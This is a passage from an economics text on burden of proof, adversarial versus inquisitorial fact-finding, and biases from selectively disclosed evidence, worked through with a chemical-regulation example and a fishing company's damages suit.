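The second party also matters when the regulator has other information that might favour the silent side. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) analyses a trial of this kind. The evidence can range from very good to very bad for a party, and the judge also considers the case's legal strength, meaning how the law and the uncontested facts bear on it. The parties do not know how strong the judge thinks the case is.

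In the chemical case, let a test result *s* run from 0 (no harm) to 1 (severe harm), and let *t*, how strictly the regulator reads the rules, also run from 0 to 1. All values are equally likely, and *s* and *t* are independent. A regulator who sees the result bans the chemical if *s* + *t* is more than 1. The firms have the result with the same chances as before, 0.9 and 0.3, independently of each other. If neither firm shows the result, an unsuspecting regulator would ban the chemical when *t* is above 0.5, but in equilibrium the regulator suspects the manufacturer and bans the chemical when *t* is above about 0.27.

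The manufacturer responds by showing every result below about 0.73, including many that are worse than average. With a result of 0.65, for example, it wins if *t* is below 0.35, while by staying silent it would win only if *t* were below 0.27. The rival shows only results above 0.73, but those can now change the ruling. A lenient regulator with a *t* of 0.2 would let a silent manufacturer widen use, but would impose a ban if the rival showed a result of 0.9.

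Che and Severinov prove more generally that the party with the heavier burden discloses more and its opponent less. The burden depends on each party's chance of being the only one with the evidence. If both have it, one of them always gains by showing it, so silence never occurs in these cases. In the example, the manufacturer alone has the result 63% of the time and the rival alone 3% of the time. If these two figures were equal, the regulator's suspicions of the two firms would cancel out, and the threshold for *t* would return to 0.5.

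Che and Severinov find that free advice from a lawyer who can predict *t* does not change the ruling in any case, provided lawyers show everything that helps their client. Without advice, the manufacturer sometimes shows a damaging result that a lawyer could have helped it hide, such as 0.65 to a regulator with a *t* of 0.5. But that regulator would have banned the chemical after silence too, so the mistake does not affect the ruling. The burden of proof therefore depends on who is likely to have the evidence, and it needs no correction for a party's ignorance of the law.

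This changes if a lawyer has a reputation for not presenting favourable evidence that the client can win without. Silence then looks less like concealment, so the judge becomes more lenient towards that side and the rulings get worse. Expensive lawyers, by contrast, can improve rulings. The judge assumes the worst of a party that neither shows evidence nor pays for advice, so a party with nothing to show hires a lawyer to avoid suspicion. A party with very bad evidence hires one to hide it. But a party with only moderately bad evidence saves the fee and discloses the evidence, so the judge sees more evidence than if advice were free.

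### Putting the burden on the right side

The regulator has to know which firm is better informed. If it wrongly counts silence against the rival in the two-state example, it permits every harmful chemical that the rival could not prove harmful, and 35% of its decisions are wrong, compared with 20% with the investigator. If the regulator picks the right firm with probability *r*, its error rate is 35% minus 30 percentage points times *r*, so over many disputes it makes fewer errors than with the investigator if it picks correctly more than half the time. Picking correctly is often easy, since a manufacturer usually knows more about its chemical than a rival does, just as the developer of an AI system usually knows more about it than outsiders do.

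But the manufacturer has reason to hide how much it knows. If it persuades the regulator that it has hardly tested the chemical, the regulator will count silence against the rival instead. The regulator can guard against this by checking facts that are harder to conceal, such as whether the manufacturer runs its own toxicology laboratory.

Even a regulator who knows exactly how well informed each firm is can end up with the burden of proof on the wrong side. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, show how this happens in cases such as medical negligence, where the patient often has only basic evidence and the physician is more likely to have the rest. The court must rule for whichever side is more likely to be right. If it presumes negligence unless the physician explains what happened, a careful physician will produce the records, so silence suggests negligence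 and the presumption is justified. If it instead dismisses claims that rest on basic evidence alone, a careful physician has no reason to produce the records. Silence no longer suggests negligence, so the dismissal seems justified too. Patients with only basic evidence then stop suing.

The two-state example has the same problem if it costs a firm a little to submit its proof. Suppose everyone expects the regulator to widen use when nobody speaks. The manufacturer then never submits proof that its chemical is harmless. The regulator hears nothing in all of the harmless cases and in 70% of the harmful ones, so after silence the chemical is harmless with probability 59%. Widening use is then the right response, so the expectation is correct, but 35% of decisions are wrong. If everyone expects a ban instead, the manufacturer submits its proof and only 5% of decisions are wrong.

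Demougin and Fluet suggest that legislators or higher courts can solve this by telling judges where to put the burden of proof. But such rules apply to large classes of cases and will not fit every one. Alternatively, the judge could announce during the hearing how the case will end if nobody produces more evidence. For example, the regulator could tell the manufacturer that it will ban the chemical unless it sees proof of safety. Demougin and Fluet regard this as a more inquisitorial role for the judge, even though the parties still supply all the evidence. They aim to give people like the physician the best incentive to take care rather than to minimize wrong rulings, but the problem of self-confirming expectations is the same.

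Which side should bear the burden also depends on how common harm is and how bad each mistake is. With chances of 0.9 and 0.3, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, silence justifies a ban as long as more than one in eight such chemicals is harmful. If half are harmful, silence justifies a ban unless banning a harmless chemical is more than seven times as bad as permitting a harmful one. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. Che and Severinov cite evidence that judges take proof beyond reasonable doubt to mean a probability of between 75% and 90%. If half the chemicals are harmful, silence implies an 87.5% probability of harm, which would satisfy some of these judges but not others.

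The remaining mistakes all hurt the party that bears the burden. In the example, the 5% of decisions that are wrong are all bans on harmless chemicals whose manufacturers really had nothing to show. A regulator who tosses a coin when the investigator's search finds nothing makes four times as many mistakes, but they hurt both sides equally, so the investigator is better on the measure of tilt.

Real decision makers also may not interpret silence as the theory requires. Block and Parker (2000) tested this in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, using experiments where the decisive facts did not come out. Their decision makers did not draw the inferences that Shin describes, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the stake equally. Equal division loses the advantage that Shin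 identifies. Suppose two parties with chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of being informed dispute a sum that belongs entirely to one of them. A judge who divides it equally after silence is wrong by half the sum in 40% of cases, an average error of 20% of the sum. Placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party would reduce the average error to 5%.

### Two searchers against one

Shin assumes that the arbitrator has the average of the two parties' information, but an investigator with access to both firms' sources would do better than either firm. If the sources are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%, and the regulator is wrong in 3.5% of cases, compared with 5% when it hears the firms. The gap is larger when the firms are equally informed, as in Iossa and Palumbo's model. If each firm has a 0.6 chance of being informed, the regulator is wrong in 8% of cases with the investigator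 and 20% with the firms.

In the two-state example, an investigator who honestly reports everything from both sources can never do worse than the firms, because it proves everything they would prove and more. Shin's result therefore depends on how much information a regulator could buy. If knowledge comes from tests that anyone can order, then in a fair comparison the investigator has as many tests as the two firms combined, and it wins. If the manufacturer knows the truth because it has made the chemical for twenty years, no budget would buy the investigator the same knowledge, and even the average of the firms' chances of knowing the truth may overstate the investigator's chance.

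A regulator that relies on an investigator can sometimes benefit from a burden of proof as well. Suppose proof of harmlessness and proof of harm require different tests, and the investigator concentrates on the first. It finds proof in 90% of harmless cases and 30% of harmful ones, so the average is still 0.6. An empty search now suggests harm, just as the firms' silence did, and a regulator that responds by banning the chemical errs in only 5% of all cases. The advantage Shin finds for the parties thus arises because proof is more likely to turn up in one state than in the other, which happens with opposed parties without anyone planning it. An investigator cannot reproduce this imbalance if a single test reveals the truth either way, because it would then be equally likely to report proof in both states.

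The procedure may also affect how much information people gather. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, Kim (2014) treats search effort as a choice. He finds that advocates search harder than a judge who investigates alone, and that the judge in the adversarial procedure also learns from their failure to disclose. Shin's assumption that both procedures have equal information then understates what the parties contribute. But Kim also finds that communication is a weakness of the adversarial procedure, and that the inquisitorial one is more accurate when this problem is serious enough, even though its judge has less incentive to search.

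The burden of proof affects how hard the firms search. If silence leads to a ban, the manufacturer can win only by proving its chemical harmless, so raising its chance of learning the truth by 10 percentage points raises its chance of winning by 5 points. If silence leads to wider use, the manufacturer gains nothing from testing. The rival's incentives are the reverse. Placing the burden on the manufacturer, which already knows more, therefore encourages it to learn still more and discourages the rival from searching. Discouraging the rival does no harm in the two-state example, because the rival's evidence never affects the ruling, but it matters when the regulator's own information might otherwise favour a manufacturer with something to hide.

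### If silence is no longer the only way to hide

The regulator can learn from silence only because a party without genuine proof has to stay silent. Suppose the manufacturer can forge a proof of harmlessness at no cost, and the regulator cannot tell it from a real one. The manufacturer will then submit one in every case, so the regulator will learn nothing from its submissions. The regulator must rely on the rival, whose evidence reveals 30% of the harmful chemicals. Its best policy is to widen use unless the rival proves harm, and it is then wrong in 35% of cases. If the rival can forge proof too, the regulator can do no better than toss a coin. With an investigator who has a 0.6 chance of learning the truth, the regulator would still be wrong in only 20% of cases.

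Shin warned that possible violations of verifiability are "an important limiting factor" for his case for hearing the parties. Vaccari quotes this warning and confirms, in a model where misreporting is possible but costly, that the inquisitorial procedure can be better.

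## How fair rules can give biased outcomes

Even if nobody can forge evidence, a decision maker who sees only what each side chose to show can be wrong on average. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) examines this problem in a civil trial. In the model, both sides search the same pool of credible evidence, and the court treats their submissions alike. The outcome can still favour one side because of what evidence costs, how it varies, and the further costs the parties face if the case continues.

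### Two parties and one pool of evidence

Suppose a fishing company sues the manufacturer of a chemical that killed its fish. The company wants high damages, and the manufacturer wants low ones. Both know the true harm but cannot prove it directly, so they turn to experts. The experts are honest and competent, but they use different methods, so their estimates vary around the true harm.

Each party consults one expert after another and pays its sampling cost for every estimate. Neither party learns how many experts the other consulted. At trial, the company shows only its highest estimate, and the manufacturer shows only its lowest. The court awards the average of the two.

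Each party does best by fixing a threshold and stopping at the first estimate that passes it. Suppose the true harm is $50,000 and every estimate between zero and $100,000 is equally likely. With all amounts in thousands of dollars, let *s* be the company's best estimate so far. The next expert beats it with probability (100 − *s*)/100, and by (100 − *s*)/2 on average. The award rises by only half of any improvement, because the court averages. Another estimate is therefore worth (100 − *s*)²/400 to the company, which should stop once this is less than its sampling cost, *c*P. The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer, whose sampling cost is *c*D. The thresholds are

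100 − 20√*c*P for the company, and

20√*c*D for the manufacturer.

If each estimate costs either side $4,000, the company stops at the first estimate above $60,000 and the manufacturer at the first below $40,000. The company submits $80,000 on average and the manufacturer $20,000, so the average award is $50,000. Each submission misses the truth by $30,000 on average, but the errors cancel because they run in opposite directions.

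### Why the court does not correct for selection

Simple averaging is one of a family of rules that Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, derive from axioms, meaning a list of properties that any acceptable rule should have. They apply the axioms to the question of whether the defendant is liable at all. The plaintiff's evidence suggests a probability *x* that it is, and the defendant's suggests a probability *y*. The court's own assessment must rise when either number rises, and must lie between the two. Swapping the numbers must not change it, and halving both must halve it. The order in which the court compares parts of the two cases must not matter, and a plaintiff who shows nothing must lose. The only continuous rules with all these properties are

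[(*x*^*q* + *y*^*q*)/2]^(1/*q*), with *q* no greater than 1,

where *q* = 0 stands for the geometric mean, √(*xy*).

If the two parties' evidence supports assessments of 0.8 and 0.2, the court's assessment is 0.5 when *q* is 1, 0.4 when *q* is 0 and 0.32 when *q* is −1. Daughety and Reinganum interpret *q* as how broadly the court reads the law, since a higher *q* makes liability more likely. A value above 1 would let a plaintiff win without evidence. With *q* = 2, for example, the court's assessment would be 0.71 if the plaintiff showed nothing and the defendant had the weakest possible case.

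A symmetric rule can still favour one side. Whenever the two submissions differ, every rule with *q* below 1 gives less than their average, so it favours the defendant even if both sides exaggerate equally. Daughety and Reinganum use the average in their worked examples, so any bias there comes from what the parties do.

A Bayesian court would start from a prior belief and update it by the laws of probability, allowing for what each side probably left out, as Shin's arbitrator does. Daughety and Reinganum doubt that a real court knows enough to do this. It cannot see how many experts a party consulted or what they cost, and the range of estimates depends on the harm the court is trying to determine, so it would have to fill these gaps with assumptions. They also cite the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who argues that parties have less reason to supply evidence if the court relies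 heavily on its prior beliefs. A manufacturer would then also have less reason to be careful, because care presumably makes favourable evidence easier to find.

American law also forbids some inferences and requires others. A court may not count silence against a person who invokes the privilege against self-incrimination. In an example from Posner, a person who is hit by a bus and sues will lose if the only evidence is that the defendant runs 80% of the buses on that route. Conversely, if an employer passes over a qualified job applicant for someone of another race and offers no evidence, the applicant wins, even if discrimination does not seem very probable on those facts alone.

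Daughety and Reinganum also give a formal argument for their approach. Under their rules, if both sides' evidence suggests the same probability, the court adopts it. A Bayesian court that considers every combination of liability and evidence possible cannot always do this. For example, if both sides' evidence suggested a probability of zero, the court's estimate would still be above zero. But the proof covers only the extreme cases of zero and one, so it is a weaker reason for their approach than the court's lack of information.

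### When one side searches more cheaply

Now suppose the manufacturer has its own toxicology laboratory and pays only $1,000 per estimate, while the company still pays $4,000. The manufacturer's threshold falls to $20,000, so it shows $10,000 on average instead of $20,000. The company still shows $80,000. The average award is now $45,000, which is $5,000 less than the true harm. In general, again in thousands of dollars, the award differs from the harm by

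5(√*c*D − √*c*P).

If the company had to pay $16,000 per estimate, the average award would fall to $35,000. An AI developer that can test its own system cheaply may have a similar advantage over an outside critic.

The side that spends more does worse here. The company spends $10,000 on average and gets 2.5 estimates, while the manufacturer spends $5,000 and gets five. A court that took high spending as a sign of an unfair advantage would therefore suspect the wrong party.

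Each side's best threshold depends on the other's when the court takes a geometric mean, but not when it takes a simple average. Suppose the company improves its evidence of liability from 0.8 to 0.9. Under the geometric mean, this raises the court's assessment by 2.7 percentage points if the manufacturer shows 0.25, but by only 0.5 points if the manufacturer shows 0.01. The company therefore searches less when the manufacturer searches hard, while the manufacturer searches more when the company searches hard. If only the company's sampling cost rises, both sides search less. Daughety and Reinganum consider this pattern realistic because George Shepherd found it in data on 369 federal civil suits.

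Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012), in *Information gatekeepers*, reach a different result in a model where two adversaries gather evidence that becomes public. When one side's cost rises, that side gathers less and its adversary gathers more. Participants in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts. A cost difference may therefore have a larger effect on how much each side contributes when each can see what the other has found than when they search independently.

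If a court knew both sampling costs and how widely the estimates vary, it could remove the bias in the example by adding $5,000 to every award. The parties would not search any differently, because a fixed addition does not change what another estimate is worth to them. The bias therefore arises only because the court lacks this information.

A court that understood how the evidence was selected might learn something from the selection. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the highest results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the data vary. A court that just averages the results it sees cannot benefit from this. Real decision makers probably fall between those who fully understand the selection and those who ignore it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the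 Design of Attention*, also model a decision maker who averages without correcting for selection, but they note that experiments suggest people are sceptical, though not sceptical enough. If so, bias in practice is likely to be smaller than in these examples.

### When the evidence itself is lopsided

Bias can arise even if both sides pay the same for each estimate. In the example so far, an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by that amount. Damages estimates may be lopsided. Legal limits on what counts as damage keep most of them low, but an inventive expert can sometimes justify a very high figure, for instance by projecting large future losses.

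Daughety and Reinganum represent this with an exponential distribution, in which the chance that an estimate exceeds *z* is e^(−*z*/*d*), where *d* is the true harm. The average estimate is still correct, but 63% of estimates are too low and a few are far too high. If each estimate costs *c*, the company's threshold is *d* ln(*d*/2*c*), provided that *c* is less than half the harm. The manufacturer's threshold, *s*, is the solution of

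*s*/*d* + e^(−*s*/*d*) = 1 + 2*c*/*d*.

The table gives the results in thousands of dollars for a true harm of $100,000.

| Cost per estimate, both sides | Company stops above | Manufacturer stops below | Average estimate the company shows | Average estimate the manufacturer shows | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 21 | 491 | 10 | 251 |
| 10 | 161 | 71 | 261 | 31 | 146 |
| 20 | 92 | 105 | 192 | 43 | 118 |
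| 31.4 | 47 | 138 | 147 | 53 | 100 |
| 40 | 22 | 160 | 122 | 59 | 91 |

If estimates are cheap, the company can keep searching until it finds one of the rare very high ones. The manufacturer can't present an estimate below zero, which is only $100,000 below the true figure, so the award is too high. If estimates are expensive, the company stops before finding a very high one, and the award is too low.

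The results depend only on the ratio of an estimate's cost to the harm. If an estimate always costs $10,000, plaintiffs with less than about $32,000 of harm get too little on average, and those with more get too much. The average award is about $23,000 for a harm of $25,000, and about $2.5 million for a harm of $1 million. These errors don't necessarily cancel out across cases, and they can affect what firms sell. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that firms may shift their research towards products that often cause small harms and rarely cause large ones.

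The finding that expensive evidence favours the defendant is less secure than the finding that cheap evidence favours the plaintiff. Once an estimate costs more than about 18% of the harm, the company's threshold is below the manufacturer's. The company may then show a lower figure than the manufacturer, which would be odd in a real trial. Daughety and Reinganum note that this can happen because the parties submit their evidence simultaneously, and that a model with submissions in turn and cross-examination might avoid it. With equal sampling costs, the award is too low only when an estimate costs more than 31% of the harm, so every case in which the award is too low has this problem.

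Part of the bias arises because the court gives equal weight to each side's most favorable estimate, however rare that estimate is. Cao and Sun give an example in which a fifth of all observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. If one side shows nines, the other shows fours and both get equal weight, the decision maker arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun instead give every observation a fixed weight before anyone knows its value, and a side that withholds an observation loses that observation's weight. The side that wants a high figure can use only a fifth of its weight, because only a fifth of its observations are nines, while the other side can use four fifths. The decision maker sees 20% nines and 80% fours, and reaches 5.

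This result holds only if the parties already have large pools of evidence. If a party can shift the weight of withheld observations to its most favorable ones, the most extreme observations again determine the outcome. A court could try something similar by making each party name its experts before they report, and by not transferring the weight of a withheld estimate to the party's other estimates. It would then have to stop the parties from secretly consulting other experts before naming any.

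In Froeb and colleagues' model of competing experts, adversarial decisions also favour the party whose interpretation of the evidence is less likely and more extreme. This bias disappears as the court gets better at judging which interpretation is more likely.

### When a second stage follows

So far the only question has been how much the manufacturer owes, but a court must often decide first whether the defendant is liable. American federal courts can hold separate trials on the two questions. When Polaroid sued Kodak over patents on instant photography, the trial on liability took place in 1985 and the one on damages in 1990.

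When a court decides liability first and damages second, the parties have different stakes in the liability stage. If the court finds the manufacturer liable, the company gains the award minus what it will spend to prove damages, while the manufacturer loses the award plus what it will spend to contest damages. The manufacturer therefore has more to lose than the company has to gain, so it searches harder for evidence about liability.

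Suppose the damages stage is the first example, with a true harm of $50,000 and estimates that cost both sides $4,000. The average award is correct, and each side spends $10,000 on average. The company's stake in the liability stage is then $40,000 and the manufacturer's is $60,000. Suppose also that the true probability that the manufacturer caused the harm is 0.5, that expert opinions on it are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each opinion costs $1,000. The court averages the best opinion from each side, and its average assessment differs from the truth by

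½[√(*k*/*V*D) − √(*k*/*V*P)],

where *k* is the cost of an opinion and *V*D and *V*P are the two stakes. The assessment averages 48.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points too low. If each side also faced a fixed cost of $15,000 to present its case on damages, the stakes would be $25,000 and $75,000, and the assessment would fall to 45.8%.

The bias is small here and shrinks in larger cases. If the harm and the costs of the damages stage were ten times as large and an opinion on liability still cost $1,000, the assessment would be only about 0.5 points too low. But if the sides pay the same for opinions, the bias always favours the defendant, whichever side the damages stage favours. The same thing can happen when the second stage is an appeal.

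Daughety and Reinganum assume that the court's chance of finding the defendant liable equals the probability of liability it has assessed. Real civil courts ask whether liability is more likely than not. If the parties in the first version of the example searched in the same way but the court found the manufacturer liable whenever its assessment was above one half, it would find liability 41% of the time, compared with half the time if the stakes were equal. The parties would probably search differently before such a court, so 41% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small bias in the assessment can produce a larger one in the verdicts.

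### Claims that nobody brings

The cost of competitive searching for evidence can deter a plaintiff from bringing a sound claim. Daughety and Reinganum measure this effect against a simple benchmark in which each party obtains one random piece of evidence at each stage and the court averages the two.

In the two-stage example without fixed costs, the claim is worth $22,000 to the company under the benchmark. Under the adversarial procedure, where both sides search as much as they like, it is worth only $16,300, because the company spends more and is slightly less likely to win. If filing the claim and presenting its case on liability cost the company $18,000, it would sue under the benchmark but not under the adversarial procedure.

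The manufacturer does not benefit either, unless the company drops the claim. The manufacturer expects to lose $33,000 under the adversarial procedure and $28,000 under the benchmark. Together the two sides spend $16,700 on evidence instead of $6,000, and most of each side's extra effort only offsets the other's.

Search costs can also use up most of an excessive award. In the lopsided example with a harm of $100,000 and estimates at $10,000 each, the average award is $46,000 too high. But the company spends $50,000 on estimates, so it keeps $96,000, only $6,000 more than under the benchmark. The manufacturer loses $166,000 instead of $110,000. If estimates cost $40,000 each, the average award is too low, but the manufacturer still loses slightly more than under the benchmark because of what it spends on experts.

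The benchmark is not an inquisitorial procedure, because Daughety and Reinganum do not model a court that investigates. They therefore do not show that such a court would do better, and they mention that giving a court so much power might cause inefficiencies, possibly greater than the biases they find. They also do not explain how to enforce the benchmark. A party allowed only one estimate would gain by secretly buying a second and showing the better of the two. Finally, they leave out how widely individual awards scatter around the average, which matters when Kobayashi and Froeb compare the parties' best evidence with the average of a neutral sample.

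### Remedies and what the court would have to know

The obvious remedy for unequal sampling costs is to tax the side that searches more cheaply or subsidize the other. In the first example with unequal costs, a $3,000 tax on each of the manufacturer's estimates would raise its cost to the company's level. A $3,000 subsidy on each of the company's estimates would instead lower the company's cost to the manufacturer's level. Either would bring the average award back to $50,000, but the tax is less wasteful because the experts' work costs $12,500 in total with the tax and $25,000 with the subsidy, compared with $15,000 without any remedy.

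In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2012) make a similar argument for burdening the stronger side in political campaigns. In their model, two parties pay to inform voters, and voters may benefit if the advantaged party's costs rise.

To impose such a tax, a court would have to know each side's cost per estimate and how many estimates it bought. Only the party knows how many it bought. The manufacturer would report too few to avoid the tax, and a subsidized company would report too many. A general tax on searching, meant to reduce total spending, has the same problem.

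Making the loser pay the winner's costs creates a different problem. After a finding of liability, the company would know the manufacturer would pay for all its experts, so it would keep hiring more, without limit, in search of a higher estimate. In the example with unequal costs, the company's best estimate would approach $100,000 while the manufacturer's would still average $10,000, and the award would rise towards $55,000.

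The government could equalize the stakes in the liability stage by adding to what a successful plaintiff receives. In the two-stage example without fixed costs, paying the company an extra $20,000 if the court finds liability would raise its stake to $60,000 and remove the bias. But the right amount equals what the two sides will spend on the damages stage, which depends on their sampling costs and often on the true harm, so the court would often need to know the harm before the trial that is supposed to establish it.

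Courts cannot easily learn these facts from past cases either. The parties also selected the evidence in those cases, and nobody recorded how many estimates they threw away. Past trials are therefore not a random sample from which a court could work out the size of the bias.

### Evidence that the court acquires itself

Daughety and Reinganum suggest that courts in adversarial systems could sometimes gather their own evidence, but do not analyse how this would change the parties' behaviour. Courts often do this in child custody disputes. A less common example is the scientific panel that federal judge Sam Pointer appointed in 1996 to examine whether silicone breast implants cause immune system and connective tissue diseases.

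*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) evaluated the panel for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts. The panel's four scientists, who served about 27,000 cases, found no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases. Other independent scientific panels reached consistent conclusions. Claims for such diseases lost value in settlement negotiations.

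To appoint a panel like this, a court needs to know which kinds of expertise the question requires and who is neutral, but it does not need to know the parties' sampling costs. The people who selected the scientists spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. One panel member nevertheless asked a defendant to fund an unrelated conference, and the plaintiffs tried to have that member removed. The judge refused, finding the member's work unbiased and the court's instructions ambiguous. The panel also depended partly on evidence the parties selected. The parties sent it more than 35 feet of documents, although some members searched the scientific literature themselves.

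The process took three years. The panel cost about $940,000, and the lawyers who represented its members cost at least another $1.16 million. This comes to about $78 for each of the 27,000 cases, but Hooper and colleagues still advise courts to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases. Another panel of four experts, in Oregon, served about 70 implant cases and finished in about four months. It cost $76,000, more than the $50,000 of harm in the fishing company's case.

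## Two selected extremes or one neutral average

In the fishing company's lawsuit, awards can be right on average even though most of them miss the true harm by a wide margin. Kobayashi and Froeb compare this scatter across procedures by treating each procedure as a statistical estimator, a rule that turns a set of results into a single guess. Their adversarial court uses the piece of evidence most favourable to each side, and their idealized inquisitor takes the mean of a neutral sample. Which rule is more accurate depends on the pool the evidence comes from.

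### Hard limits and long tails

Take the lawsuit's first pool of estimates again, where every error of up to $50,000 in either direction is equally likely. Each side still shows only its most favourable estimate and the court awards the midpoint, but each now buys a fixed number of estimates, *n*. A neutral investigator buys 2*n* estimates, as many as the two sides together, and reports their mean. Both awards are right on average. With amounts in thousands of dollars, their variances (the average squared errors) are

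10,000*n*/[2(*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)] for the midpoint of the two extremes, and

10,000/(24*n*) for the neutral mean.

With ten estimates per side, the variance is 34 for the two extremes and 42 for the neutral average, which correspond to typical errors of $5,900 and $6,500. The extremes do better because the true harm lies halfway between the upper and lower limits, and the highest of one side's ten estimates and the lowest of the other's are usually close to those limits.

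In another pool, errors have no limit. They follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most common and larger ones become exponentially rarer in both directions. The table compares this pool with the first one. A single estimate has the same variance (833) in both, so the variance of the neutral mean is also equal across the pools.

| Estimates per side | Variance of the midpoint, hard limits | Variance of the midpoint, long tails | Variance of the neutral mean, either pool |
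|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| 5 | 99 | 306 | 83 |
| 10 | 34 | 323 | 42 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 339 | 8.3 |

In the long-tailed pool, the typical error is $18,000 with ten estimates per side and no smaller with fifty. More searching pushes the company's highest estimate further from the truth without making the size of the exaggeration more predictable. A neutral investigator with only three estimates would be more accurate than two parties with fifty each. But in the pool with hard limits, the investigator would need about 450 estimates to match the two parties' accuracy.

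Most measurement errors probably fall between these cases. If errors are normally distributed, the midpoint has a variance of about 143 with ten estimates per side, so the neutral mean is clearly better. Even when errors have hard limits, the mean is more accurate if each side has fewer than eight estimates.

The comparison changes if the decision maker has no time to read many results. Di Tillio and colleagues compare one random result with the best of *k* results, for an evaluator who knows *k* and allows for the selection. With normal errors, the selected result is more informative. The best of ten has about a third of the variance of a single random draw, and as *k* grows without limit, the evaluator can learn the truth from one selected result. With exponential errors, the selected result is less informative than a random one. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases,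 because selection then raises results by a predictable amount and leaves them equally informative. A regulator who can read only one result may therefore prefer a party's best result to a random one, although with normal errors the mean of all the results would be better still.

The advantage of extremes in the first pool also depends on requiring the inquisitor to report the mean. An inquisitor who had all twenty estimates and knew that errors had hard limits could instead report the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. This would have a variance of 11, a third of what the two parties achieve with ten estimates each. To do better than this inquisitor, the parties must contribute something besides selection. Kobayashi and Froeb attribute the parties' advantage to superior information, and an earlier paper by the same economists shows how this information can reach a jury that does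 not know it is there.

### A naive jury that gets it right

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, study a jury that starts with a prejudice and treats the evidence as a random sample, although the parties have selected it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes the model as a coin-flipping experiment. Each flip is a piece of evidence, and heads favour the plaintiff. The defendant's liability is the probability *p* of heads, which both parties know and the jury does not. Each party pays *c* per flip and shows only the results that help it. The jury's prejudice works like a set of imaginary earlier flips, *a* heads and *b* tails, to which it adds the *H* heads and *T* tails that the parties show. Its estimate of liability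 is

(*a* + *H*)/(*a* + *b* + *H* + *T*).

The plaintiff has to flip 1/*p* times on average to get a head, so a head costs it *c*/*p*. A tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*). One more head raises the estimate in proportion to the tails already counted, *b* + *T*, and one more tail lowers it in proportion to the heads, *a* + *H*. If the parties have the same amount at stake and each stops when another result is no longer worth its cost, then

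(*a* + *H*)/(*b* + *T*) = *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the jury's estimate is exactly *p*.

For example, suppose that each water sample has an 80% chance of pointing to the manufacturer's chemical. A sample costs $1,000, and damages are $125,000 times the jury's estimate. A result that helps the company costs it $1,250 on average, while one that helps the manufacturer costs $5,000. Suppose also that the jury starts out as if it had already seen one sample against the manufacturer and three in its favour. The company then shows 15 results and the manufacturer one, so the jury counts 16 out of 20 results against the manufacturer, or 80%. If the jury starts with the opposite prejudice, the company shows 13 results and the manufacturer three, and the jury again reaches 80%. Each party shows more results when the jury starts out against it, and helpful results cost less for the party that is right.

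In the first version, the company takes about 19 samples on average and the manufacturer takes five. A neutral investigator who took 24 samples would typically miss the true figure by eight percentage points, even before a prejudiced jury saw the results. The parties do better because they know the true figure and keep searching until they have as many results as that figure makes worthwhile.

This result requires both parties to produce evidence, and a firm enough prejudice can stop one of them from doing so. If the jury starts as if it had seen two samples against the manufacturer and six in its favour, the jury's initial estimate is still 25%, but the manufacturer no longer gains by showing anything. The company then raises the estimate only to about 76%. The result also requires the parties to have equal costs. If a sample costs the company twice as much as it costs the manufacturer,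 the jury's final estimate is 67%.

The prejudice must also be a kind that evidence can outweigh. Botelho reports a reply by the economists Farmer and Pecorino, who model a jury with a multiplicative bias. In a simple version, the jury counts each of the company's results as half a result. More evidence does not dilute this bias, because the discount applies to every new item, and the estimate again ends up at 67% instead of 80%. Farmer and Pecorino find that competition between the parties can make the jury's original bias worse. Botelho lets the court decide whether to appoint its own expert and which party's evidence to use. He finds that the litigants' behaviour then depends on the court's prior beliefs, and that these beliefs affect the outcome.

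### Competing readings of the same evidence

Parties can also disagree about evidence that everyone has seen. In Froeb and colleagues' model of competing experts, each side offers a probability distribution that could have produced the evidence, and the mean of that distribution is the award the side proposes. The court tries to choose the distribution under which the evidence was more probable.

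A court that always recognises the more likely explanation pushes both sides to the best one. If the plaintiff exaggerates at all, the defendant can offer a slightly more likely explanation with a lower award, and win. A court that sometimes makes mistakes leaves room for exaggeration. With likelihoods *L*P and *L*D, the plaintiff wins with probability

*L*P^λ/(*L*P^λ + *L*D^λ),

where λ measures how well the court distinguishes the two explanations. If λ is zero, the court tosses a coin and each side makes the most extreme claim it can. As λ rises, both claims move towards the best reading.

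Froeb and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1 and two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for $1 million, the best reading of the evidence is an award of $349,000. The plaintiff proposes $507,000 and the defendant $253,000. The plaintiff wins only 43% of the time, but the average award is $362,000, which is $13,000 too high.

The bias favours the plaintiff because both pieces of evidence point to low damages. They are in the lower half of the scale, so there is more room above the best reading than below it, and a party loses less credibility by exaggerating upwards. The plaintiff also proposes a distribution with about twice the variance of the defendant's, in effect arguing that the evidence is a poor guide to the true damages. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy. The defendant instead treats the evidence as precise.

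For the parties in a single case, the scatter matters much more than the bias. The court awards one of two proposals that are $254,000 apart, so the standard deviation of the award is about $126,000. A court that awarded the average of the two proposals, weighted by their chances of winning, would remove this scatter but not the bias.

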